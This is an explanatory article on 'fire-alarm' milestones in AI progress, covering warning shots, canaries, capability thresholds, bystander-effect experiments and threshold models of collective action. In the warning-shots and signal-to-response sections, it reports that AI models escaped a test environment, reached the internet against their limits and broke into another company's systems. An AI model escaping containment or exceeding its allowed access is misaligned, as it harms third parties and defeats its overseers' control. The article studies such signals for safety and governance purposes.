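# Fire-alarm milestones in AI progress and the strategic response to them

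## What a fire-alarm milestone is

A fire-alarm milestone is a development in artificial intelligence (AI) that signals that highly capable or dangerous AI is close and makes it widely acceptable to act on this at once. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the top danger level for hacking in the company's safety rules. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

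That announcement moved one company, but a fire-alarm milestone in the full sense has to move many people who work elsewhere and cannot inspect the model themselves, which is much harder.

The "highly capable" AI in the definition usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts, and its working definition is systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Small changes in wording can change forecasts a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the same paper, the median date for machines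 that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Recent progress makes both dates look late, but the 69-year gap shows how a milestone could be good evidence that AGI is near under one definition and poor evidence under another.

An AI can be dangerous without being general. Abilities develop unevenly, so a model might write code like an expert but fail at simple physical reasoning. A model that can break into well-protected computers is a problem even if it does badly at other tasks.

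Writers on AI policy call the companies that train the most capable models frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff usually see a new ability before anyone else does. For example, according to *What happened* (2026), an analysis of a security incident at OpenAI, Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model internally for six weeks before telling the public it existed.

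### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AGI, introduced the idea of a fire alarm for AGI in a 2017 essay, which argued that there would be none. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which students in a room filling with smoke stayed calm because the others seemed calm. He argued that any sign of AGI would remain open to dispute until AGI itself arrived.

An alarm can give evidence that something is near, and it can also make it acceptable to act. It does the second by creating common knowledge: everyone knows that it is time to leave, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. Yudkowsky observed that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, since bells so often ring when there is no fire. On this view, people still walk out when the bell rings because the bell, unlike the smoke, makes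 it socially acceptable to leave.

AI milestones have mostly been more like smoke than a fire alarm. People have at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as signs that AGI would be imminent. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* points out that machines have since managed all of them without wide agreement that AGI was at hand. The release of ChatGPT came closer to being a fire alarm. It raised public awareness of AI and was followed by much more attention to AI safety, although it did not settle how far off AGI was.

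Grace (2021), writing for the research project AI Impacts, was agnostic about whether a fire alarm for AGI would come and doubted that it mattered so much. In Grace's view, the fear of looking frightened slows people down but doesn't paralyse them. Evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person. If that is right, without a single decisive alarm people would respond later, possibly much later, but could still act.

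Later writers kept the phrase and loosened its meaning. In *AI fire alarm scenarios* (2021), Peter McCluskey defined an alarm as roughly anything that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than the author Brian Christian then did. McCluskey's candidates ranged from computing budgets of $100 billion a year to malicious software that rewrites itself. McCluskey admitted that the probabilities were guesses and that nobody should expect a defense of them. The list is still useful because it gives separate odds for valid and false alarms, and people can agree that it is time to act yet be wrong about what is near. For a burst of giant venture-capital deals, McCluskey put the chance of a valid alarm at 20% and of a false one at 15%.

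*Security mindset fire alarms and trigger signatures* treats the alarm as something to be engineered. The designer combines several kinds of detector because nobody knows which kind of fire to expect, automates the detection so that bribery or persuasion can't affect it, makes the signal unambiguous, and writes down what to do when the alarm goes off.

The term "fire alarm" can now refer to almost any milestone that should trigger a response. This loose sense is convenient, but it tends to leave out the social part of the idea, without which it is hard to explain why good evidence so often prompts no response.

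### Warning shots, canaries and capability thresholds

Several neighbouring terms overlap with this one, and people often use them interchangeably.

A warning shot is an event in which AI does harm, or nearly does, short of catastrophe, and so reveals a danger. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fire alarms concern what AI can do, and normally nobody gets hurt. AISafety.info gives the example of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would be a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. There was no such agreement when AI systems reached gold-medal level in 2025, so the result was not a fire alarm.

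A warning shot is effective only if people blame AI for the harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay that favours halting the development of more capable general AI, gives the example of a pandemic that someone starts with a chatbot's help. The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved, and tracing a pathogen back to a conversation with an AI model would be harder still. The public might therefore learn nothing about AI from such a pandemic, even if it killed millions of people.

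*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024; first released in 2021) defines a canary as a milestone on which several later advances depend, so that reaching it gives early warning of them. One of its examples is the combination of many-layered neural networks with stochastic gradient descent, a method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. This combination arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. A canary can look unimpressive, and it takes specialists to recognize how much later progress depends on it.

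The word "canary" was used more loosely before then. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed fully autonomous driving as a canary for AGI. Driving looks like a poor canary in the stricter sense, because many other problems have to be solved first and it is not clear how much else depends on it.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. One example is OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for reaching this level, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can find flaws unknown to a program's makers, and build working attacks on them, across many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to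 finish, given only a general goal. By September 1, 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Such a threshold can work without public alarm, because only the people who promised to act on it need to be convinced that it has been met.

| Signal | What happens | Who has to be convinced | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-alarm milestone | AI gains an ability that people take as a sign that highly capable or dangerous AI is near | Most people concerned, each of whom must also know that the others are convinced | Olympiad gold, had people agreed in advance on what it meant |
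| Warning shot | AI does harm or nearly does | The public and officials, who must attribute the event to AI | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Canary | Researchers make an advance that several later ones depend on | Specialists who follow the field | Many-layered networks with gradient descent |
| Capability threshold | A model reaches a level of danger that someone set in advance | The developer or government that set the level | OpenAI's Critical level for hacking |

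One event can belong in more than one row, and signals of different kinds can arrive together. When OpenAI slowed the training of its newest models in August 2026, it cited both the Hugging Face break-in and the early results on Astra. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much effect either would have had alone.

### What people might do when the alarm goes off

Stabilisation means slowing, halting or jointly controlling AI development so that the danger stops growing. The slowdown at OpenAI was a mild version. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a much stronger measure, a general halt, which might begin when evidence emerges that some AI system poses an acute risk of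 catastrophe. Timing matters for both, because a halt that starts after dangerous models have spread cannot reverse that spread, and one that starts long before most people see a reason for it will struggle to win support or to last. A single company's pause is also limited by its competitors' progress, and OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its own soon.

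A defensive strategy assumes that the capabilities will spread anyway, and aims to protect people, software and institutions before they do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, is the clearest case so far. Anthropic gave a small set of trusted security teams access to its Claude Mythos models so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before more widely available models could exploit them. The strategy depends on how long a capability takes to spread from the first model that has it to widely available ones. That time may be getting shorter. *What happened* quotes an April 2026 letter in which the British government told businesses that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

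These strategies help each other up to a point, since delay gives more time for repairs, but they also compete for the public worry that an alarm creates. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that when this worry goes into resilience, less pressure remains for prevention, and it expects AI-assisted cyberattacks to lead mostly to more AI in cyber defence. Anthropic has similarly argued, about the misuse of its own Claude models, that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial to defenders. People who want a halt will see using more AI for defence as a wasted alarm, though those who think a halt is unattainable will probably see it as a good result.

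### From signal to response

*Taking control* (2023), a proposal for an international body to oversee AGI, calls for emergency infrastructure that includes at least detection systems so that officials notice trouble quickly, alarms so that the people tracking the risks can reach those in charge, and a way to halt development and deployment. Between the alarm and the halt, people have to accept together that the danger is real, and somebody has to decide what to do. Equipment can't do either of these. The full sequence is therefore signal, recognition, shared acceptance, decision and response.

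The chain can break at any link, so it can be unreliable even if each link is fairly reliable. If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, a signal would lead to a response only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real links are surely not independent, and nobody knows the true odds.

The signal may appear where no outsider can see it. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would probably never have gone through pre-launch reviews and outside testing.

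In the same case, OpenAI failed to recognize the significance of evidence it already had. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen models reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

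A signal that everybody has noticed can still fail to produce shared acceptance. People may worry privately but take each other's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Gradual change makes this worse because no particular moment feels like the time to object. When police forces and armies began to use armed or gas-dropping drones, each new step caused at most some local outrage and then became normal.

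Even people who agree that something big is coming may decide to speed up. A striking demonstration of AI-written drone software would quite plausibly lead to more military funding rather than restraint. McCluskey would rather have no fire alarm than one that persuades generals that human-level AI is five to ten years away and worth a Manhattan Project.

Finally, the response has to be prepared in advance. *Taking control* recommends that regulators rehearse a halt in regular drills, with working lines of communication to AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power. Without that preparation, officials would have to draft the rules, locate the data centres and negotiate with other governments after the alarm had gone off. The response time (from recognising a signal to putting an effective measure in place) could then easily exceed the lead time (from the signal to the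 danger it warns of).

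## How an alarm gets a group to act

### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky based the fire-alarm metaphor on an experiment that Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked students to fill in questionnaires, then fed white smoke into the room through a vent to see whether anyone would report it. The smoke eventually became thick enough to make people cough.

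In an experiment where smoke entered a room, 75% of the students who sat alone reported it. When a student sat with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke, only 10% did. When all three people in the room were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups.

The groups made up entirely of real participants are the most informative, because nobody in them knew anything special. In the groups with actors, a student who copied two calm companions may have been reasoning sensibly, since the companions might have known something, and Grace finds that result unsurprising for this reason. If each of the three real participants had behaved like a student sitting alone, and independently of the others, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98). Latané and Darley observed 38%. Of the 24 students in these groups, one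 reported the smoke in the first four minutes and only three ever did.

The students who stayed put said they had rejected the idea of a fire, not that they had been frightened and hidden it. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke: the first person in a group typically took about 20 seconds, while students on their own typically spotted it within five. Latané and Darley put this down to manners, because people avoid staring around a room when they are in company.

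In a companion experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure, and led each to believe that nobody else, one other person or four other people could also hear it. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who believed that four others were listening. The students could not see each other, so calm faces can't explain this result. The usual explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, describes as people taking less responsibility because they assume others will step in.

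*Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, names diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance as the two main causes of inaction in groups. An alarm mostly reduces pluralistic ignorance. A ringing bell may show people that it is acceptable to leave the building, but everybody can still assume that somebody else has phoned the fire brigade.

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues reviewed the many studies that followed in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and confirmed that a person is less likely to help when others are present. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which Fischer and colleagues think people recognise faster and more clearly. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were real participants instead of actors playing calm.

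An earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues, reported in The Psychologist, found that having company made people much less likely to help when the danger was low, but hardly affected them when it was high. Participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. People may be even more likely to help outside the laboratory. PsyBlog's *Bystander Effect And The Diffusion Of Responsibility* describes more recent research suggesting that trying to help is the norm in public places.

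People therefore seem least likely to act when the danger is ambiguous and they are among strangers who look calm. Most evidence of dangerous AI is ambiguous, much more like smoke than like a large violent man. But researchers at the leading AI companies often know each other, so they may be less prone to inaction than the public.

### Why a bell can do more than smoke

Pluralistic ignorance reinforces itself, because people who are reassured by calm faces look calmer themselves. The group ends up less worried than its members would have been apart, even though nobody has lied. Grace discusses a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a woman who had stayed in the room said she had been looking for "even just the slightest little thing" from someone else.

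Yudkowsky thinks that people in this position hesitate because they are unsure what the others think, though they believe it is because they are unsure whether there is a fire. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they should hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke, since an alarm is weaker evidence of fire.

A simple model shows that this is at least coherent. Suppose that acting together with others brings a gain *b*, acting alone has a cost *c*, and staying put brings nothing either way. Someone who thinks that the others will join with probability *q* can expect

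*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*

from acting. This is positive when *q* > *c*/(*b* + *c*), so the person should act if the chance of company exceeds that ratio.

The gain *b* depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving together is worth 20 if the fire is real, and that leaving alone is worth -2 because it is embarrassing. If smoke means a 20% chance of fire, *b* is 4, and each person needs to be more than one-third sure that the others will leave too. But everyone looks calm, so each person puts that chance at 10%, and they all stay. If a bell means only a 5% chance of fire, *b* falls to 1 and the required confidence rises to two-thirds. Yet if each person is 95% sure that the others will leave when the bell rings, they all leave. The bell is weaker evidence of fire than the smoke, but it gets people to leave because it changes what they expect each other to do.

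The model fits fires somewhat less well than AI, because a person who leaves a burning building alone still escapes the fire. The loss from acting alone, *c*, therefore shrinks as the danger becomes plain and eventually becomes a gain, after which people leave whatever the others do. (Something similar might explain the result with the large brute.) A company that stops AI work alone loses ground to its competitors and is still exposed to whatever they build, so *c* can stay high even when the danger is obvious.

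Even when every member of a group knows about the danger, the group may fail to act because its members are unsure what the others know. Imagine two AI companies, each of which would pause if its managers were confident that the other would. Both have privately seen the same alarming test result. If the first company's managers think the second hasn't seen it, they expect the second to carry on, so they carry on too. If they learn that the second company has seen it, they still have to wonder whether it knows that they have. If it doesn't, it will expect them to carry on and will do the same. Each further message between the companies would settle one doubt but leave another of the same kind. A public event that both companies see each other watching removes all these doubts at once by making the danger common knowledge.

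Even so, common knowledge of a danger doesn't guarantee action. As long as people who act alone end up worse off than if they had stayed with the group, "everybody stays" is as stable as "everybody goes". Anyone who is sure the others will stay should stay too, however frightened they all know each other to be. The group also needs a shared expectation about what people do when the signal comes, which people already have for fire bells.

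### Who goes first

In the model above, people guess what others will do, but in real crowds they can often watch each other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in exceed the drawbacks for that person. Its main example is a riot, but it also lists strikes, helping in emergencies, and leaving a boring lecture as applications.

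In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

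The two crowds are nearly identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one as a crowd of radicals and the other as a single troublemaker watched by solid citizens. In general, if a share *r*(*t*) of the crowd has acted by time *t*, the share at the next step is *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *F*(*x*) is the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*, which can happen almost at once if there is a small gap near the bottom of the distribution of thresholds.

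We therefore cannot infer from a profession's silence that its members are unworried. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme case, in which every member of a group has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act once one other person does, but nobody starts because nobody has a threshold of 0. If every researcher in a field were willing to sign the second public warning but not the first, the field could look exactly like one with nothing to warn about.

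Macy and Evtushenko also found that cascades may be less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests. In the original model people are perfectly consistent and will wait forever for their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko let them act a little early or late, so that a person with threshold *T* acts with probability

1/(1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

when a percentage *L* of the group has already acted. The number *m* controls how consistent people are, and at *m* = 0.2 they depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. This is enough to get past small gaps. In Granovetter's broken crowd, each of the two people with threshold 2 would have a 45% chance of joining at the next step after seeing only one person act, so at least one of them probably would.

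They then simulated groups of 100 with normally distributed thresholds averaging 25, using the spread at which Granovetter had found a tipping point. When people were perfectly consistent, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When people were slightly erratic, participation reached 100% within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 needed 10 steps, but groups of 10 remained very unpredictable because a small group has wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might jump a gap by accident.

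Both papers used simulations, and neither tested the model on real crowds. Still, the effect of group size is relevant to AI, where the groups range from a handful of frontier developers to the general public. If the model is roughly right, public concern should eventually spread by itself once enough people are sympathetic, but joint restraint by the developers could depend on whether one particular company is willing to be the second to hold back.

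An alarm can start a cascade when nobody is willing to act first, since nobody has to take the blame when a bell rings. It can also lower everyone's threshold at the same time, so that a gap between thresholds no longer stops the cascade.

### Grace's objection

Grace tentatively accepts that people in groups underreact but doubts that literal fire alarms fix this in the way Yudkowsky describes. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, but the participants who sat with actors stayed in the room. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, so it is little more than an anecdote. In another filmed experiment, people heard an alarm and waited for someone to tell them what to do, many of them growing more nervous. They left promptly when a person in a vest told them to go.

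One of Grace's examples is the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. Ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers could see smoke and hear alarms but reportedly thought they had time to finish their meals. Grace cautions that the alarm may simply have come too late.

It is hard to see how an alarm could create common knowledge of any particular risk if nobody knows how likely a fire is when it rings. And if people sometimes ignore alarms, no one can be certain that others will take this one seriously.

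So what do alarms do? Grace's own guess is that they mostly alert people who had not noticed the fire, for example because they were asleep. Beyond that, Grace suggests several ways in which a bell could make it easier to leave:

- It is objective evidence. Someone who smells smoke has to defend their nose, but anyone can point to a bell. Grace compares this to buying from IBM or hiring McKinsey.
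- It provides an excuse. A frail mother who insists on going outside at the first sign of smoke would do just as well, and so, Grace claims, would beer outside. People can then leave without appearing frightened.
- It carries authority. In schools and university dorms, staying inside means a row with the management or the fire brigade. The people who wrote the rule did so long before and far away, so they could be cautious without embarrassment.
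- It is unbearable. Grace once fled an Oxford dorm so many times in quick succession that the thought of fire was no longer very worrying, though the noise still was.
- It triggers a promise. Someone can say in advance that they aren't too worried about the smoke but will go if the alarm rings, which sounds less fearful than going now.

None of these has to happen to everyone at once, and most can work gradually, which is why Grace sees no need for a single decisive alarm.

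Grace also questions whether fear of looking scared is the real obstacle, since wearing a cape in public feels similarly difficult, and so would leaving a crowded room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling past the window. Perhaps people dislike standing out in any way, or feel that walking out amounts to asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. Announcing that one is going outside because one is unreasonably cautious should make leaving harder if people fear looking scared, but easier if they fear seeming to lead. Grace suspects it would make leaving easier, though nobody seems to have tested this.

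The logical objection sets too high a standard, because an alarm can work without creating common knowledge in the strict sense. That would require certainty at every level, which no alarm can provide. In the simple model, people leave as soon as *q* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). If that ratio is two-thirds, an alarm that people expect others to obey four times out of five is enough. Authority and promises also work partly through expectations, since a student who knows that the management will clear the building can be confident that they won't stand on the lawn alone. Several of Grace's mechanisms are ways of raising *q*, and Yudkowsky could accept them without conceding much. The noise is different, because it would drive out even someone who didn't care what the others did.

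### Alarms in real buildings

Research on evacuation supports Grace's main factual point, that other people still influence whether someone leaves after an alarm sounds. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested how 150 people, one at a time, responded to a fire alarm in a physical room or a virtual copy of it. Participants were either alone or with a bystander who ignored the alarm or left. Compared with participants who were alone, they were more likely to evacuate when the bystander left and less likely when the bystander stayed. The pattern was the same in virtual reality, although people responded less to the virtual alarm and the passive bystander had less influence.

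Both people in the room could hear the alarm, yet one calm stranger still influenced whether the other person left. This suggests that hearing an alarm together is not enough to make leaving acceptable. The result also fits Granovetter's threshold model, because one person getting up made it easier for the next to do so.

*Human Response During Fire Events* (Khan, 2021), a review of behavioural research, lists denial, social dynamics and the suspicion that an alarm is a test or drill as reasons people delay. The first action people most often report taking in a fire is telling somebody else. That looks more like Grace's picture of concern growing through conversation than like a whole crowd acting together. *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires* (Kuligowski, 2009) similarly treats evacuation as a process in which people interpret what they see and hear before they decide what to do.

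People sometimes misinterpret the alarm. Construction Innovation's *Study shows low public recognition of the temporal-three evacuation signal* (2001) describes interviews in which Canadian researchers asked members of the public about the standard evacuation sound. Few recognised it, and people usually associated it with something else, such as a busy phone or an alarm clock. Everyone can hear an alarm like that without it becoming common knowledge that there may be a fire. Guylène Proulx, an evacuation researcher at Canada's National Research Council, wrote a bulletin on the wider problem, *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000).

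Bells do empty schools, though, partly because schools drill children from an early age to walk out when they hear one. Because the whole class drills together, each child learns both what to do and what everyone else will do, which is the shared expectation that the simple model requires. Much of the effect that Yudkowsky attributes to the bell may come from the drill. Grace makes the related point that if people had discovered fire alarms in nature, equally sensitive to fire, they probably wouldn't run outside so fast on hearing one.

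People who have had fire safety training may still not know how to evacuate. In October 2003 a fire in the 36-storey Cook County Administration Building in Chicago killed six people. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports that 85% of the occupants who answered a survey had received fire safety training, but only 20% understood the evacuation procedure. Frequent drills can also teach people to assume that every alarm is another drill. *Evacuation* (Proulx and Richardson) recommends that the building's designers and managers write a fire safety plan with the fire department before anyone moves in. Every tenant gets a copy, and the managers post parts of it around the building.

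### What an AI milestone could share with a fire alarm

Grace thinks a fire alarm's most important function is alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, and this is also the easiest function to copy for AI. AI companies see new abilities before anyone else, so most of society is unaware of them at first. A published result can alert some of those people, and it doesn't have to reach everyone at once to be useful.

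A milestone can also serve as objective evidence. Grace observes that it is easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary. It is likewise easier for an official to cite a measured result than a private unease. But people can accept the result and still disagree about what it means, whereas with a fire bell they argue only about whether there is a fire.

Common knowledge is harder to achieve. A famous enough release makes everyone aware that everyone else has seen it, as ChatGPT's largely did. But there was no agreed idea of what people should do next, so nobody had much reason to expect the others to do anything in particular.

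A milestone doesn't come with authority, excuses, annoyance or promises, so somebody has to attach them in advance. OpenAI had defined its Critical level for hacking before Astra came near it, which presumably made it easier for staff to support a pause, because they could point to the rule instead of admitting they were frightened. Grace suggests something like a fire warden, a person inside a company with standing authority to order a project stopped. A government could supply the annoyance, as an alarm does with its noise, by making it expensive to carry on. Grace thinks Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgment.

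Fire alarms in buildings have another advantage because everyone agrees on the response, which is to go outside. People alarmed about AI might want to halt development, strengthen defences or develop advanced AI before a rival does, so a group could be entirely convinced of the danger and still fail to act. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the others will act but thinks they are equally likely to choose any of these three responses. The chance that the others will choose any one response is then only 30%, which is too low even for the person in the earlier example who needed to be one-third sure.

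Nobody has drilled for an AI milestone the way schools drill for fires. A school can practise often and tolerate many false alarms because emptying the building takes a few minutes and costs little. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive, so companies and governments can't regularly rehearse a full response. They could rehearse the parts that don't require stopping a run, such as who calls whom and who has the authority to stop what. Rehearsing together would also give each of them some evidence of whether the others intend to act on a real alarm.

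## Will AI progress ever give a clear signal?

Even a rehearsed response needs a trigger. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that AI progress short of a working AGI would never provide one that everyone would recognise and that would let people act without worrying that they had panicked too early.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky began with inventors who misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that when experts say something is decades away, they mostly mean that they can't see how to do it, which feels the same whether the invention is two years away or fifty.

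Both anecdotes are fairly accurate, although they show less than Yudkowsky wants. Wilbur told the first one himself at a dinner in Paris in 1908, joking about how bad he was at prophecy. He had made the remark after a disappointing summer of glider trials. The brothers' next glider flew much better, and they started planning a powered machine, so they had changed their minds about a year before they succeeded.

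Fermi's figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollections. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if they might die of it. Within months, experiments showed that splitting uranium releases the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs, and Fermi was soon working on how to build one. Yudkowsky also writes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power might be fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation.

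Experts can be badly wrong a few years ahead, but these two realized that success was coming before it happened. They are also only two cases, and Yudkowsky picked them because the forecasts failed. Fusion researchers have made the opposite mistake for decades by expecting success too soon.

The next premise is that the timing of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while almost everyone else knows only an average amount. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Szilard had understood the danger early enough to have Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt in August 1939, six years earlier. But his alarm also led him to press his colleagues to keep their results secret, which made it harder for outsiders to see what was happening.

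Yudkowsky also thought that AI researchers judged how far away AGI was by how painful their current tools were to use. He asked people online how old a neural network result had to be before one computer science graduate could match it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. Abilities can now go from difficult to routine faster than that. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

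The most interesting premise is that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because people are unsure how hard tasks are for machines. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought, and only a little about progress in AI.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *u* be the typical error in people's estimate of how capable AI is, and *v* the typical error in their estimate of how capable it must be to do some task. AI then surprises everyone by just managing the task. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the share of the surprise that should go towards thinking better of AI is

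*u*² / (*u*² + *v*²)

and the rest should go towards thinking less of the task. If people are three times as unsure about the task as about AI, the share is only a tenth.

But the premise gets weaker when one system can do many unrelated tasks, since people are unlikely to have overestimated the difficulty of them all. With *n* tasks that look equally hard, *v*² in the formula becomes *v*²/*n*. Nine tasks would raise the share from a tenth to a half, provided that nobody chose those nine from a longer list because the system could do them.

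Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that most people who gave dates for AGI had any model of progress behind them. At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. In a 2016 survey, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but those asked about automating every occupation gave 121 years. Yudkowsky took this difference as a sign that they were making the numbers up. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The second group had first dated the automation of several particular jobs, and each of those dates may have pushed the last one further out.

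### A die and a countdown

Yudkowsky concluded that people would probably stay in about the same state of knowledge until very near the end, which could be true even of perfect forecasters.

If you roll a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is 20 rolls. After 50 failures it is still 20, because past rolls don't affect future ones. The correct forecast just before the winning roll is therefore still 20 more rolls, even though the 1 comes up on the next one.

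Researchers' forecasts used to look much like this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a 2016 survey, in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2058, with a 2019 survey of different researchers, who gave even odds by 2060. The wait had gone from 42 years to 41. People who answered both surveys gave a later date the second time, moving from 2062 to 2076. That can be reasonable too, because someone who doesn't know how many sides the die has should begin to suspect, after a long run of failures, that it has more than 20.

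Preparation can be urgent even when the expected wait stays constant. If rolling a 1 on a twenty-sided die means disaster, the chance of disaster within the next ten rolls is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), so anyone who needs ten rolls to prepare should start at once. Yudkowsky gives similar advice.

AI progress would be more like a countdown if researchers knew what was missing. Suppose AGI needed five more breakthroughs, each taking four years on average. The expected wait would be 20 years, and it would fall by four years with every breakthrough. Yudkowsky in effect claims that nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain, so the number looks as large after each one as it did before.

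If a measured ability has doubled at regular intervals for several years, forecasters can estimate when it will reach a given level, but they still have to judge whether the trend will last. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, which proved too slow because the faster progress continued.

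Even with a perfect trend, people can predict only when AI will reach a certain score. They may still have to guess which score amounts to AGI, or to a particular danger.

### Grace's slower alarm

Grace expects concern about AI to build gradually until AGI arrives. She compares this to how people came to accept that the Earth is round, even though no single event made it obvious to everyone at once.

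Yudkowsky thinks people who are worried about AI today can either act on uncertain evidence or wait for an alarm that won't come. Grace thinks people can decide to act at any point as the evidence grows, and should correct for how nonchalant the whole conversation tends to be.

Some surveys show the kind of slow build-up that Grace describes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting events) about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'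 from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

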